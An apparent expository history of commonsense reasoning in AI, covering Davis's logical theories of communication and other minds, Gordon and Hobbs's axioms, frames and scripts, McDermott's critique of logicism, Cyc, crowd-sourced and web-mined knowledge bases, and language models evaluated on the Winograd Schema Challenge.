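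### Telling someone something

Davis's *Knowledge and Communication* (2005) presented a first-order theory of acts of communication much more complicated than John's remark about his jack. The theory can represent Alice telling Bob that she doesn't know whether he locked the door, or that he has never told her anything she didn't already know. Each possible world is also a situation in branching time, which lets the theory represent changes in what people know.

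In this theory, a speaker can only tell people things that the speaker knows to be true. When the speaker finishes, speaker and hearer have common knowledge that the statement was true when the speaker began. These assumptions justify some everyday inferences. For example, Bob confesses to Alice that he has cheated on her, and she replies that he has never told her anything she didn't already know. Her reply must be true and it applies to his confession, so Bob now knows that she already knew.

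In another example, Anne doesn't know of any sister, but she knows that someone would have told her if she had one. She would remember being told, so she can deduce that she has no sister. People similarly infer that they have no younger brother because they have never heard of one. Davis turned this plausible inference into a deduction by adding a premise about what others would have said.

A theory in which people can talk about their own statements risks paradox. Suppose a statement is misleading if it is true when the speaker begins it and false by the time he finishes. John tells Sara that it is raining, and the rain stops as he speaks. He then says, "I have just misled you." If this is still true when he finishes, his latest statement did not mislead her, which makes it false. If it has become false, he has misled her again, which makes it true. Davis avoids the contradiction by letting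 one act of speaking convey every statement that both people know to be equivalent, so that no single statement counts as "what John said". He proved that the theory is consistent if time advances in discrete steps.

The theory does not cover lies, requests or forgetting. *A First-Order Theory of Communication and Multi-Agent Plans* (Davis and Morgenstern, 2005) added requests and commitments, but had to prevent speakers from making statements about them.

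Davis also could not prove that people remain ignorant of a fact after learning something unrelated. Suppose Sam does not know whether Herbert Hoover invented the vacuum cleaner, and Jack tells him the price of tea in Shanghai. Sam obviously still doesn't know about Hoover, but this does not follow from the axioms. They allow Sam to have known beforehand that tea has this price if and only if Hoover did not invent the vacuum cleaner, in which case he could now deduce the answer. Ruling this out would require specifying everything Sam knows, which is rarely possible. Davis called the problem entirely open.

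### People who know every consequence

In the possible-worlds account, a person knows everything that follows logically from what they know, because it is true in every world they cannot rule out. Anyone who knows the axioms of geometry therefore knows every theorem. This problem is called logical omniscience. The muddy children puzzle depends on this kind of perfect reasoning, since Carol assumes that Bob would have worked out whether his own forehead was muddy if hers had been clean. If Bob wasn't paying attention, she can conclude nothing from his answer.

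Davis considers three ways to treat other people's reasoning and finds none satisfactory. One is to assume nothing about how they reason. This allows for someone who knows that Paris is in France and London is in England, but not that London is in England and Paris is in France. Nobody could predict such a person or usefully talk to them.

Another simplification is to assume that people reason perfectly. They don't, and no one could, because it would take too much computation. The assumption does little harm in card games, where players can think the whole situation through. But a teacher has to think about what students have failed to understand, and Davis and Marcus knew of no workable theory for that.

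The remaining choice is to assume that people draw some conclusions and miss others. But a long proof consists of small steps, so anyone who accepts the premises and misses the conclusion has missed some step that looks obvious. The theorist must decide where people stop reasoning, perhaps by assuming that they know whatever has a short proof from what they already know.

Davis argues against the proposal that people know exactly those facts that have short proofs. Ordinary conversation depends on listeners making inferences that, as far as anyone knows, can take long chains of steps, so people know some things that have no short proof. They can also fail to know facts that do have one. For example, it can be hard to tell whether a small network of points and lines has a route that visits every point exactly once, even though writing down such a route would prove in one line that it exists.

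Writers can judge in practice how much their readers will work out, since a children's story, a mystery novel and a mathematical article each rely on different reasoning abilities. Davis thinks that a theory would need to describe in detail what particular kinds of people know and can work out, and that no existing theory comes close.

Philosophers have tried to repair the possible-worlds account itself. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's answers fail. Others add impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail, so that a person may not rule out a contradiction. The book chapter *Epistemic Logics* finds this approach more successful but leaves open which impossible worlds to allow. Choosing them is much the same problem as deciding where people stop reasoning.

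### The horse's head

In the film *The Godfather*, the Mafia boss Don Corleone sends his lawyer, Tom Hagen, to tell the producer Jack Woltz to give the singer Johnny Fontane a leading part. Woltz refuses and insults the don. In the next scene he wakes up to find the severed head of his favourite stallion in his bed. Viewers see only the bedroom, the head and Woltz's horror, but they understand at once that this is a threat. Davis and Marcus break down what they understand into layers, each inside the one before:

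| What the viewer understands | Kind of layer |
|---|---|
| Hagen foresaw that | mental state |
| Woltz would realise that | mental state |
| Hagen had the head put there in order to | purpose |
| get Woltz to realise that | mental state |
| Hagen could easily have him killed | hypothetical |
| if Woltz does not do as he is told | hypothetical |

In *The Logical Depth of Reasoning about Other Minds* (2017), Davis adds that the act also punishes the insult, that Woltz will be safe if he hires Fontane, and that the two men have more or less common knowledge of all this. To support this analysis, he points out that the scene would mean something different if there were a dead spider in the bed, or if the horse were standing in the bedroom alive and well. Knowing that gangsters send threats this way helps viewers understand the scene faster, but Davis argues that they still need to grasp all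 the layers.

The muddy children puzzle is easy by comparison. Davis and Marcus noted in 2015 that logicians had analysed a dozen variants of it in half a dozen logics, but that nobody knew how to represent what happens between Hagen and Woltz. By 2017, Davis thought that existing logics could express much, but not all, of the content of such scenes. Logics exist for nested knowledge, ability, time and goals, and he wrote out Hagen's threat in an informal mixture of them.

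The larger gap was in the background knowledge. In the puzzle, the father's statement and the children's answers supply nearly everything Carol needs. To understand that the horse's head is a death threat, viewers need to know what people love and fear, how hard it is to get a horse's head into someone's bed, and what a man who has done it might do next. Davis wrote that researchers could not yet even characterise this knowledge, so they could not tell whether their logics could express it. His theory of communication does not cover the scene either, because Hagen makes the threat without saying anything.

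Davis ranked other scenes by difficulty. He thought researchers were closest to representing an old sailors' tale in which polar bears cover their black noses while stalking seals, partly because the only goals in it are to eat and to survive. The hardest was a chapter of *Sense and Sensibility* in which four people make polite conversation around a secret engagement. The possible-worlds account can represent the fact that Edward does not know that Elinor knows about his engagement to Lucy. But the four also have strong and very different feelings, and conventions prevent them from speaking openly.

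Davis emphasised the depth of the nesting, which reaches six or more logical operators in the *Godfather* scene. However, Szymanik, in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, reports a result suggesting that the number of layers of "you believe that I believe" may not be what makes such reasoning hard to compute. People also have to decide how many layers a situation calls for. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, treat this decision as a separate step when they discuss tests of language models.

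### Other people's goals

A person gives a planning program its goal, and the program looks for actions it can carry out itself to achieve it. Davis points out that understanding other people often means working in the opposite direction, from actions to goals. Readers of the Mona Lisa story start from what the thief did and infer that he wanted to own the painting and stay out of prison. This requires a theory of which goals are plausible, which a planner does not need. Readers can seldom work out the whole plan, so they have to reason about parts of it. They may also realise that someone's plan will fail when that person does not, whereas a planner considers only plans that it expects to work. Planners also usually aim to reach some state once, but the Louvre's goal was to keep its paintings where they were, and after the theft it adopted a new goal, to get one back.

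Logicians have defined some of these concepts. In a 1990 theory by Cohen and Levesque, a persistent goal is something that a person believes is not yet true, wants to be true later, and will keep wanting until they believe it is achieved or impossible. Recovering the painting could be such a goal. But if the museum gave up the search only to save money, its goal was never persistent by this definition. The definition also doesn't help a reader guess what a stranger wants.

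### Gordon and Hobbs's theory

Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs worked on a far larger scale than Davis. Their book *A Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* (2017) took fifteen years, according to USC Viterbi's *Everything a Computer Wanted to Know About Humans* (2017). Its 1,400 first-order axioms are divided among 29 theories of psychology, on subjects such as memory, plans and emotions, and 16 background theories, on subjects such as sets, change and causality. Hobbs explains that they wrote the background theories after drafting the psychological ones, which had relied on those background concepts throughout.

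Gordon says in *The Commonsense Psychology Resource Page* that a large analysis of planning strategies determined what the theory should cover. The theory therefore avoids one weakness of microworlds, which is that researchers choose their own test cases. It is also closer to Hayes's aims than to Davis's, because it records how people believe they think, whether or not psychologists would agree.

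Hobbs and Gordon (2010), in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, build up their main axiom about goals in steps. They begin with the rule that anyone who wants an effect also wants its cause. But people act on their beliefs about causes, which may be wrong, and often have several ways to get what they want. With both corrections, and slightly simplified, the axiom is:

Goal(a, e2) ∧ Believe(a, Cause(e1, e2)) ∧ Etc → Goal(a, e1)

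Someone who wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on will normally want to flip the switch. Etc stands for whatever else has to be true for this to follow, and works like the condition "not abnormal" in circumscription.

Trying to achieve a goal means taking a step towards it because the step leads there. If Pat wants to meet Chris and drives to a shop without knowing that Chris is there, the drive may lead to a meeting, but it is not an attempt to meet Chris. A person succeeds only if the attempt brings about the goal. A student may study for the final exam, score zero, and still pass the course because the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest. That student tried to pass, but neither succeeded nor failed.

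One of Davis's test questions about *The Godfather* is why Hagen did not kill Woltz. The goal axiom can answer this, because a dead producer cannot hire Fontane, so killing Woltz would not serve the goal of getting Fontane hired. Davis also asks why Don Corleone does not arrange for a better film with Fontane in the lead. This would get Fontane a leading part too, so the axiom makes it one of the don's goals unless Etc rules it out. Viewers can rule it out from what they know about money, pride and insults, but the axiom has only Etc in place of that knowledge.

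## Critics of deduction, and Cyc's attempt to encode everything

Researchers in symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit symbols, disagreed about the reason for gaps like the one that Etc covers in Hobbs and Gordon's axiom. Marvin Minsky, Roger Schank and later Drew McDermott thought deduction was a poor model of thought, so they did not expect more axioms to help. Douglas Lenat thought the theories were too small. From 1984 he led Cyc, a project to write down most of what an ordinary adult knows.

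### Frames and scripts

Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, thought that the facts in logical theories were too small and too separate to explain how quickly people understand things. *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974) instead proposed frames, which are data structures for stereotyped situations, such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. A frame's top levels contain what is always true of the situation. Below them are slots, each with conditions on what can fill it and usually a default. The birthday party frame includes details that a dictionary definition might omit, such as wrapped presents, party games, balloons, and a cake with candles to blow out.

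In a new situation, a program picks a frame from memory and tries to match the frame's slots to what it observes, replacing defaults as it goes. If the match fails, the program uses a network linking the frames to find another one to try.

Minsky illustrates the benefits of frames with an example from Eugene Charniak's doctoral thesis. Jane is invited to Jack's birthday party and wonders if he would like a kite. She shakes her piggy bank, and it makes no sound. Young readers understand that she has no money for a present, although neither "money" nor "present" appears in the story. A friend then tells Jane that Jack already has a kite and "will make you take it back". The last kite mentioned is Jack's old one, but "it" means the one Jane would buy. In a frame for buying presents, the slot for the item returned to the shop must contain the present, so a program using the frame would never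 consider the old kite.

Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, and the psychologist Robert Abelson developed the same idea for sequences of events in 1977. Their restaurant script has roles such as customer and waiter, and scenes for entering, ordering, eating and leaving. If a story mentions only that a man ordered lobster, paid and left, a program can use the script to infer that he ate it. Mueller's restaurant program used scripts in this way, so it would have recorded that Nicole paid for her soup even though it was free.

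Davis and Marcus credit this informal tradition with identifying many kinds of inference that logicians had barely studied, including analogy and reasoning from past cases. But they warn that its theories can become vague, and that research can turn into collecting striking anecdotes and writing programs that work on only a handful of examples. Minsky admitted that he often proposed representations without specifying the processes that would use them.

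Patrick Hayes replied in 1979 that most of what frames express is ordinary logic in a new notation. The cake slot, for example, becomes:

∀x (BirthdayParty(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → ∃y (Cake(y) ∧ ServedAt(y, x)))

This means that every birthday party has a cake unless the party is abnormal in that respect, and circumscribing Ab makes the cake a default. The formula captures the content of the slot but does not specify when a program should consider birthday parties, and for Minsky, specifying that was a large part of a frame's purpose.

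### Minsky's case against logic

Minsky added an appendix on why he expected logical systems to fail. One problem was relevance. Suppose a program has a rule that it should not cross the road if a car is coming. To cross, it would have to prove that no car is coming, which it usually can't. A fuller account of blind driveways and speeding drivers only makes the proof harder. A program in PLANNER, a programming language from MIT, could instead make a limited attempt to prove that a car was coming and cross if the attempt failed. Logicians had no good equivalent in 1974, but default logic and circumscription, both from 1980, gave them one.

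Another example was the axiom that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. It seems reasonable, but applied without limit it makes everything near everything else. People use the rule for a few steps and then stop. Minsky complained that logic completely separates facts from the rules of inference, so an author has nowhere to write "do not apply this more than three times".

A theory that measures distance can avoid this trouble, since two steps of at most 100 metres add up to at most 200. Minsky mentioned numerical measures, but he wanted a more general approach in which programs store, with each fact, advice about when to use it. Bar-Hillel had found such advice missing from McCarthy's advice taker.

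He also doubted that consistency was worth having. He argued that people hold contradictory beliefs, and that what matters is how they deal with the contradictions. He told of a famous mathematician who learned that one further step in his proof would produce a paradox, and who answered that he would simply not take it.

### McDermott changes his mind

Minsky had never been a logicist, the AI term for someone who wants to base the field on logic, but McDermott had been a leading one. He had supervised Davis's doctorate at Yale, helped invent non-monotonic logic and written the logic of time that handles two-handed block stacking. He announced his change of mind in "A Critique of Pure Reason", which circulated in 1986 and appeared in the journal *Computational Intelligence* in 1987 with commentaries by other researchers.

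McDermott first reconstructed the reasoning behind the logical programme:

1. Intelligent programs need a great deal of knowledge.
2. Programs must represent this knowledge somehow.
3. Researchers can and should write the knowledge down before they write the programs.
4. The notation needs a semantics, an account of what its sentences mean, and the only serious candidate is the one from mathematical logic, based on models.
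5. The only inferences that this semantics justifies are deductions.

The programme therefore depends on much of thought being deductive. McDermott had come to believe that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". Someone who sees an empty soda cup and works out how it got there is looking for an explanation, and people seldom prove that their plans will work.

This undermines step 3. An author who writes axioms without a program can test them only by working out what follows from them. If the important conclusions do not follow deductively, that test is a poor way to judge the axioms.

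Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, discuss McDermott's example of deciding whether a paper clip would do as a key chain. Deciding this requires knowing how wire bends, how it passes through holes, and how big keys usually are. A logicist hopes to write general axioms about shapes and materials once and have them combine to answer this question and thousands of others. But a program has to find the few useful axioms and put them together, and deduction provides no method for doing this.

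McDermott considered six defences of the programme and rejected them all. One was that axioms at least give programmers a good vocabulary, which resembles Davis's claim that a program might share a theory's concepts but not its logic. McDermott answered that nobody can judge a vocabulary without seeing what a program does with it. Another defence was to add a meta-theory, a second set of axioms about which deductions to make. He thought there was nothing to say about meta-theories in general and too much to say about any particular one, and that anyone who wrote one powerful enough would simply be programming. He also thought non-monotonic logic could not solve the programme's problems, because the Yale shooting problem had shown that it could give the wrong conclusions and because no program can compute its conclusions in every case.

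### The logicists reply

In *Logic in AI* (1986), McCarthy wrote that he was not discouraged, since he had never expected the logical approach to be easy. He put his hopes in non-monotonic reasoning, which researchers had barely begun to explore. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he reported that his group had already produced two formalisms that dealt with the shooting problem.

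McCarthy also thought McDermott had drawn the line between deduction and other reasoning in the wrong place. In his view, someone making a plan builds a simplified model of the situation and does something very like proving that the plan will work in that model. The planner needs other kinds of reasoning to decide that the model fits the world well enough. McCarthy conceded that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know separately from how they use it. Still, he called logic "the only game in town", and predicted that anyone who devised another general language for common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

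*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a short draft in McCarthy's files, gives a different answer. A person who sees that two sides of a triangle are equal and concludes that two angles are equal may be relying on a mental picture. Geometry can still reach the same conclusion by deduction, which helps anyone giving a machine geometric knowledge. By this argument, whether a theory can usefully reproduce a conclusion matters more than how people reach it. Davis's deduction that Anne has no sister fits this argument well, but he had to supply the key premise himself, so the deduction does not explain how Anne would think of that premise.

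The computer scientist Jon Doyle, who had worked with McDermott on non-monotonic logic, agreed with most of the critique but not with its pessimism in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987). In his view, reasoning is something an agent does, and whether a step is worth taking depends on what the agent wants as well as what it believes. A default, for example, is a preference for making a certain assumption. On this view, researchers can still write down an agent's beliefs, preferences and plans before they start to program.

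Bobrow and Stefik, of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, thought McDermott had not gone far enough. In their experience, experts' most useful knowledge is missing from textbooks, and researchers discover it only by building a program, letting an expert watch it go wrong, and correcting it. Writing the knowledge down in advance therefore leaves out much of what a program needs. They would use logic only to show the assumptions and steps behind a conclusion after some other process has found it.

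Other critics thought the deepest problem was contradiction. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, gave the logicists credit for making researchers study the content of knowledge. But he argued that a contradictory set of beliefs has no model, so on the logicists' account of meaning, a single contradiction makes everything a person believes meaningless. Carl Hewitt, the MIT computer scientist who had designed PLANNER, made a similar objection in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He imagined one theory that entails that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant is safe on a given day, and another that entails that it isn't. Deduction works well within each theory but cannot settle the dispute between them. Hewitt expected computers to need hundreds of thousands of such small theories, many of which would conflict.

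In his 2017 survey, Davis called the critiques important but attributed logic's decline to the success of machine learning from large collections of text, "which neither Minsky nor McDermott anticipated or welcomed". Frames and scripts also lost ground to machine learning. Davis's explanation is about what researchers chose to work on, so McDermott could still be right about deduction. Even then, Davis's weakest claim for a theory would still hold, because it concerns what a reasoner knows, not how it reasons.

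### Cyc

Lenat drew a different lesson from the failures of early AI. Programs with specialist knowledge worked well within their subject but gave absurd answers outside it. One of his favourite examples was a medical program that would diagnose measles when given a description of a rusty old car. He thought a program with broad knowledge could fall back on general facts or an analogy when its specialist rules didn't cover a case.

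Cyc, whose name comes from "encyclopedia", began in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, with an initial budget of $50 million, according to the philosopher Copeland in *CYC*. Lenat and his colleagues planned to take 400 sample articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia and encode their content, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. This background knowledge was the important part, since encyclopedias leave out facts such as that people are awake when they sign treaties. The plan allowed ten years, after which Lenat expected Cyc to know enough to learn by reading.

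Davis and Marcus found that the team seems to have dropped the 400 articles early on without announcing it. Cyc had about 100,000 terms by 1994, when Lenat founded Cycorp to continue the work. OpenCyc 4.0, a public version released in June 2012, had 239,000 concepts and just over two million facts, most of which only placed things in categories. ResearchCyc, a version for researchers, had 500,000 concepts and five million facts in 2015. The full system reached about 1.5 million terms by 2017 and eventually about 30 million assertions, after about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million.

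That comes to about 15,000 assertions per person-year. Davis and his coauthors wrote axioms and definitions about containers at a rate of about 600 per person-year. Much of the difference is probably in what the two groups were writing, since an axiom that supports a proof about a beetle under a cup takes longer to write than the statement that a spaniel is a dog.

### Contexts and specialised reasoners

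Nobody could keep 30 million assertions free of contradiction, so Cyc's builders divided the knowledge base into contexts called microtheories and required consistency only within each one. Dracula can be a vampire in the microtheory for Bram Stoker's novel even though the one for everyday life rules out vampires. Microtheories form a hierarchy, and each inherits the assertions of the more general ones above it, so a question about the novel can use ordinary facts about doors and windows. This answers Birnbaum's objection about a single error, because a contradiction causes harm only in a microtheory that includes both conflicting assertions. But a person or program must then choose the right microtheory for each question.

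Cyc also had difficulty with speed, because its language, CycL, is more expressive than first-order logic, and general theorem provers for such languages are extremely slow. Lenat's team separated the language in which people write knowledge from the data structures that the program reasons with, so Cyc can store one fact in several forms. More than a thousand specialised reasoners work on these forms, each fast at one kind of problem, such as checking membership of a category or comparing dates. Most assertions are defaults, so Cyc can find arguments for and against a conclusion and then weigh them. This design supports much of McDermott's criticism, because programmers built much of Cyc's skill into the specialised reasoners and the rules for choosing among them.

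### What outsiders could learn about Cyc

Researchers have reported using Cyc to improve web searches, answer questions and analyse intelligence reports. The project published very little in its first 15 years and only somewhat more after that. By 2015 nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc knew and could do, although some organisations had carried out private ones.

Outsiders who tried to use Cyc gave conflicting reports. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, whose 2010 study Davis and Marcus quote, examined ResearchCyc and found it badly organised. It had more than 20,000 microtheories in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep. Some were almost empty, and redundant links between categories made the structure hard to follow.

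In *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016) explains why Cyc would be hard to test fairly. Anyone can test a translation program by checking its translations, but Cyc has no particular task. Most of its assertions are presumably true, because people wrote them by hand. An evaluation would have to estimate how much common sense is missing, and nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of it. Newcomers also find the system hard to use and even harder to inspect, so an evaluation would need Cycorp's help.

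Davis proposed giving Cyc sets of commonsense inferences and asking, for each failure, whether it lacked the knowledge or could not use it, either because its reasoning was too weak or too slow or because it preferred a wrong answer. He also asked Cycorp to publish examples that Cyc handled, with variations to show why it did not follow wrong lines of reasoning. Davis suspected that keeping the wrong rules from interfering was harder than having enough rules, which was McDermott's worry about the paper clip on a much larger scale.

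Davis reported that most AI researchers, including many who work on representing knowledge, regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure. He thought it more telling that researchers used almost anything else when they needed facts about the world. He compared this to mathematicians ignoring Mathematica and trying to extract formulas from Wikipedia. Customers had paid for Cyc for 30 years, however, so it was presumably useful to them. Outsiders could conclude little from this without knowing what Cyc did for those customers.

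A few years later, a set of questions generated from Cyc to test the common sense of other AI systems gave a partial view of what Cyc contained. Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, found that many questions came from the same few patterns, with 247 asking about things likely to be damaged on hitting concrete. He thought the questions mostly showed a huge taxonomy and "a random collection of inference techniques". Test questions may not show a system at its best, but few other examples from Cyc were available.

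### Facts from crowds and from the web

Experts wrote most of Cyc. ConceptNet, which grew out of a project at MIT, collected everyday facts from ordinary volunteers, which is much cheaper. It stores each fact as a link between two concepts. In 2014 Davis and Marcus asked it what is made of wood and got mostly sensible answers, such as tables, chairs and pencils. They then looked closely at a small published fragment of the network:

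| Links | What is missing |
|---|---|
| eat HasSubevent swallow; person Desires eat; person AtLocation restaurant | How often each holds: the first always, the second often, the third occasionally |
| cake AtLocation oven; cake ReceivesAction eat | Time, since nobody eats a cake while it is in the oven |
| cook IsA person; oven UsedFor cook | The difference between a cook and the activity of cooking |
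| cook UsedFor satisfy-hunger; cake UsedFor satisfy-hunger | How each is used, since people eat only the cake |
| restaurant UsedFor satisfy-hunger | Whose purpose it is, since the customers want food and the owner wants money |

A robot that took the fourth row literally might try to cook the chef. The last row shows a limit of the notation, in which a link joins only two things. A logician would add a third argument, as in UsedFor(restaurant, satisfyHunger, customer). Similarly, HoldsAt in Mueller's event calculus would distinguish the time when the cake is in the oven from the time when someone eats it. Volunteers can't easily supply such distinctions, because they would first have to learn a theory of time or purpose and apply it consistently. Experts could repair the network afterwards, but at enormous cost.

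Other researchers extracted facts from web pages instead of relying on volunteers, often using simple patterns. From the phrase "pianists such as Yuja Wang", for example, a program can infer that Yuja Wang is a pianist. Probase used patterns of this kind to build a taxonomy of 2.8 million concepts and 12 million category links, with 92% accuracy. NELL, a program at Carnegie Mellon University that had been reading the web since January 2010, had collected 89 million candidate facts by January 2015 and rated about two million of them with high confidence. But it gave 99.6% confidence to the claim that "louis_pasteur_and_robert_koch" was a scientist, and in June 2015 it listed 9,047 amphibians and no poems. Web mining worked best for categories and names. It produced little of the knowledge in Davis's theories, such as why a beetle stays under a cup, because people seldom write such things down.

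### Lenat's last proposal

By 2023 language models, neural networks trained on far more text than NELL ever processed, could answer many of the everyday questions that Cyc's builders had hoped to answer by coding knowledge by hand. That year Lenat and Gary Marcus responded with *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, a paper on how ideas from Cyc might improve language models. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including explaining its answers, reasoning about other minds, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping track of context. They argue that language models fall short on many of these, whereas Cyc can show every step from its assertions to a conclusion.

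They propose combining Cyc with language models, not replacing the models. Cyc could check a model's answers and reject false ones, or generate large numbers of true statements to train it on. A language model could also suggest new assertions for people to approve, which would reduce the work of writing them by hand. The paper reports no experiments on any of these combinations, so it shows what Lenat thought Cyc was good for but not how well the idea works. Checking also works only where Cyc has the relevant knowledge, and without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot tell how often that is.

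Lenat died on 31 August 2023, weeks after the paper came out. Commercial customers had provided all of Cycorp's funding since 2016, and its *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) offers companies "human reasoning, knowledge, and logic at enterprise scale". The uses of Cyc known by 2025 relied on standard methods from expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules within one subject. Lenat had started Cyc to get beyond such programs.

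## The view that common sense can be learned from text

Probase and NELL had collected little common sense from the web, because people seldom state it outright. Other researchers thought that ordinary text still contains this knowledge, because writers take it for granted and their sentences are consistent with it. A program that learns to predict those sentences might pick it up.

### Learning by prediction

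Suppose a story reads "Lisa picked up the newspaper, walked into the kitchen and dropped it on the". The next word could well be "table" or "floor", but hardly "lawn". To get the odds right, a program has to reflect that kitchens have tables and floors, and that a newspaper goes where its holder goes. Mueller wrote axioms for the second fact, including one that stops the newspaper's old position from persisting. A language model can pick up both facts from a single procedure:

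1. The program splits a text into words or parts of words and represents each one as a list of numbers.
2. It combines these lists, using many layers of simple arithmetic, into a probability for every word that could come next. The arithmetic depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random.
3. It checks how much probability it gave to the word that the author actually wrote.
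4. It changes every weight slightly, in the direction that would have made that word more probable.

The program repeats this over a huge amount of text, a stage researchers call pre-training. They often add fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. Nobody has to choose a predicate such as In, define it or write a rule about it. Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists of numbers, so what the network learns about suitcases partly carries over to boxes and trunks.

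In *Deep Learning* (2015), the neural network pioneers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton contrasted their approach with logic. They wrote that networks use only large arrays of numbers and simple operations to perform the quick, intuitive inference behind "effortless commonsense reasoning". In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) applied neural networks to text, which they said "encodes human knowledge in the form of natural language". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) also aimed to replace hand-made knowledge bases with raw text in *Unsupervised Deep Structured Semantic Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, went further in a 2023 interview, arguing that predicting the next word well means understanding the reality that produced it.

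Prediction also handles exceptions and vague words, which gave the logicians much trouble. Each new word can change a network's probabilities. "Tweety is a bird" makes "flies" likely, and adding that Tweety is a penguin makes it unlikely. The network needs no default rule for this and never has to repair a contradiction between axioms. Minsky's puzzle about "near" does not arise either, because the network has no rule of transitivity to apply a thousand times in a row.

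However, nobody can look up which facts a network has learned or check a proof of its answer. A high probability for a sentence about birds may reflect only common wording, not any facts about birds. In *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, Saba (2018) argued in response to Trinh and Le that data-driven methods could not be serious models of the reasoning that understanding language requires. Davis and two colleagues had already designed a test to distinguish knowledge of the world from familiarity with common wording.

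### The rules of the Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the test in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence."

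In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Readers seem to work this out from what they know about councils, permits and protests. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern developed the idea in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). Their best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase.

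A proper Winograd schema has to satisfy six rules:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun that could refer to either.
3. Changing the word changes what the pronoun refers to.
4. The kinds of thing involved must not settle the answer. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant breaks this rule, since pills cannot be pregnant.
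5. Common associations between words must not settle it either. If a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can guess the answer from how often "racecar" and "fast" occur together.
6. Both sentences must sound natural and be so easy that a reader hardly notices the ambiguity.

A program sees only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any clue other than the changed word, such as the order of the nouns, suggests the same answer for both sentences, so it is right only half the time. Levesque and colleagues concluded that "clever tricks" with word order or groups of words would not work. They called a schema that satisfied the fifth rule "Google-proof".

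They expected McCarthy's approach, with its explicit knowledge and reasoning procedures, to be the most likely way to pass. The trophy sentence depends on a rule Davis had analysed in logic: an object does not fit in a container if it is too large or the container is too small. But if statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it".

Davis wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour. The published collection has 285 sentences, and researchers usually report scores on the first 273.

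### The 2016 contest

The commonsense reasoning community chose this test for itself. Charlie Ortiz, one of the contest's organisers, told IEEE Spectrum that other areas of AI had challenge problems and his field did not, so researchers met in Cyprus to find one. His employer, the speech software company Nuance, offered a $25,000 prize.

The contest took place in July 2016 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. Schemas were hard to write, so the first round used 60 pronoun problems without matching twins, taken mostly from published books. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that people scored above 90% on these problems. A program needed at least 90% in both rounds to win.

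Six programs from four contestants took part. The best scored 58% and the worst 32%, while guessing would have scored slightly below 50%. No program reached the second round, which would have used real Winograd schemas, and Nuance later withdrew the prize. Most entrants had given their programs the knowledge needed for the published examples, which didn't help with new ones. The best program was a neural network trained on pairs of causes and effects.

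The main obstacles for the knowledge-based programs were translating text into logic and finding the background facts, not explicit reasoning. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) describes a program by Sharma that uses answer set programming, a descendant of Reiter's default logic. When a person translated the sentences and supplied the background knowledge, the program solved 240 of the 285 problems. With an automatic parser and a search engine in place of the person, it solved 120. Mueller had faced the same two obstacles.

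### From 64% to 90%

Trinh and Le's method avoids both bottlenecks. It replaces "it" with each candidate in turn and asks a language model which sentence is more probable. They got better results on the schemas by scoring only the words after the pronoun. For the trophy sentence, the program compares

P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because **the trophy**)

with

P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because **the suitcase**)

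and picks the candidate that gives the higher probability. Scoring the whole sentence also counts the probability of the candidate itself, before the model has seen the word that decides the question.

A combination of 14 such models scored 63.7% on the 273 sentences in June 2018. The previous best had been 52.8%, hardly better than guessing. Four of the models were trained on Stories, a collection of nearly a million web documents. Trinh and Le chose these documents because their phrases overlapped most with those in the test questions, but the documents did not include the answers.

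Trinh and Le also compared the probability of each word under the two candidates. In 97 of 133 questions, the deciding word, such as "big", was one of the two words that did most to favour the right answer. They took this as evidence that their models had a good grasp of common sense. But a later analysis found that 37 of the 273 sentences broke the fifth rule, and that the models scored 84% on those and 61% on the rest.

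In 2019, researchers had much better pre-trained models and began to fine-tune them on large numbers of Winograd-like questions. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, fine-tuned it on about 1,300 pronoun problems that students had written for an easier test, and on 2.4 million sentences made by hiding repeated nouns in Wikipedia text. Their best model scored 72.5% on the challenge in May 2019.

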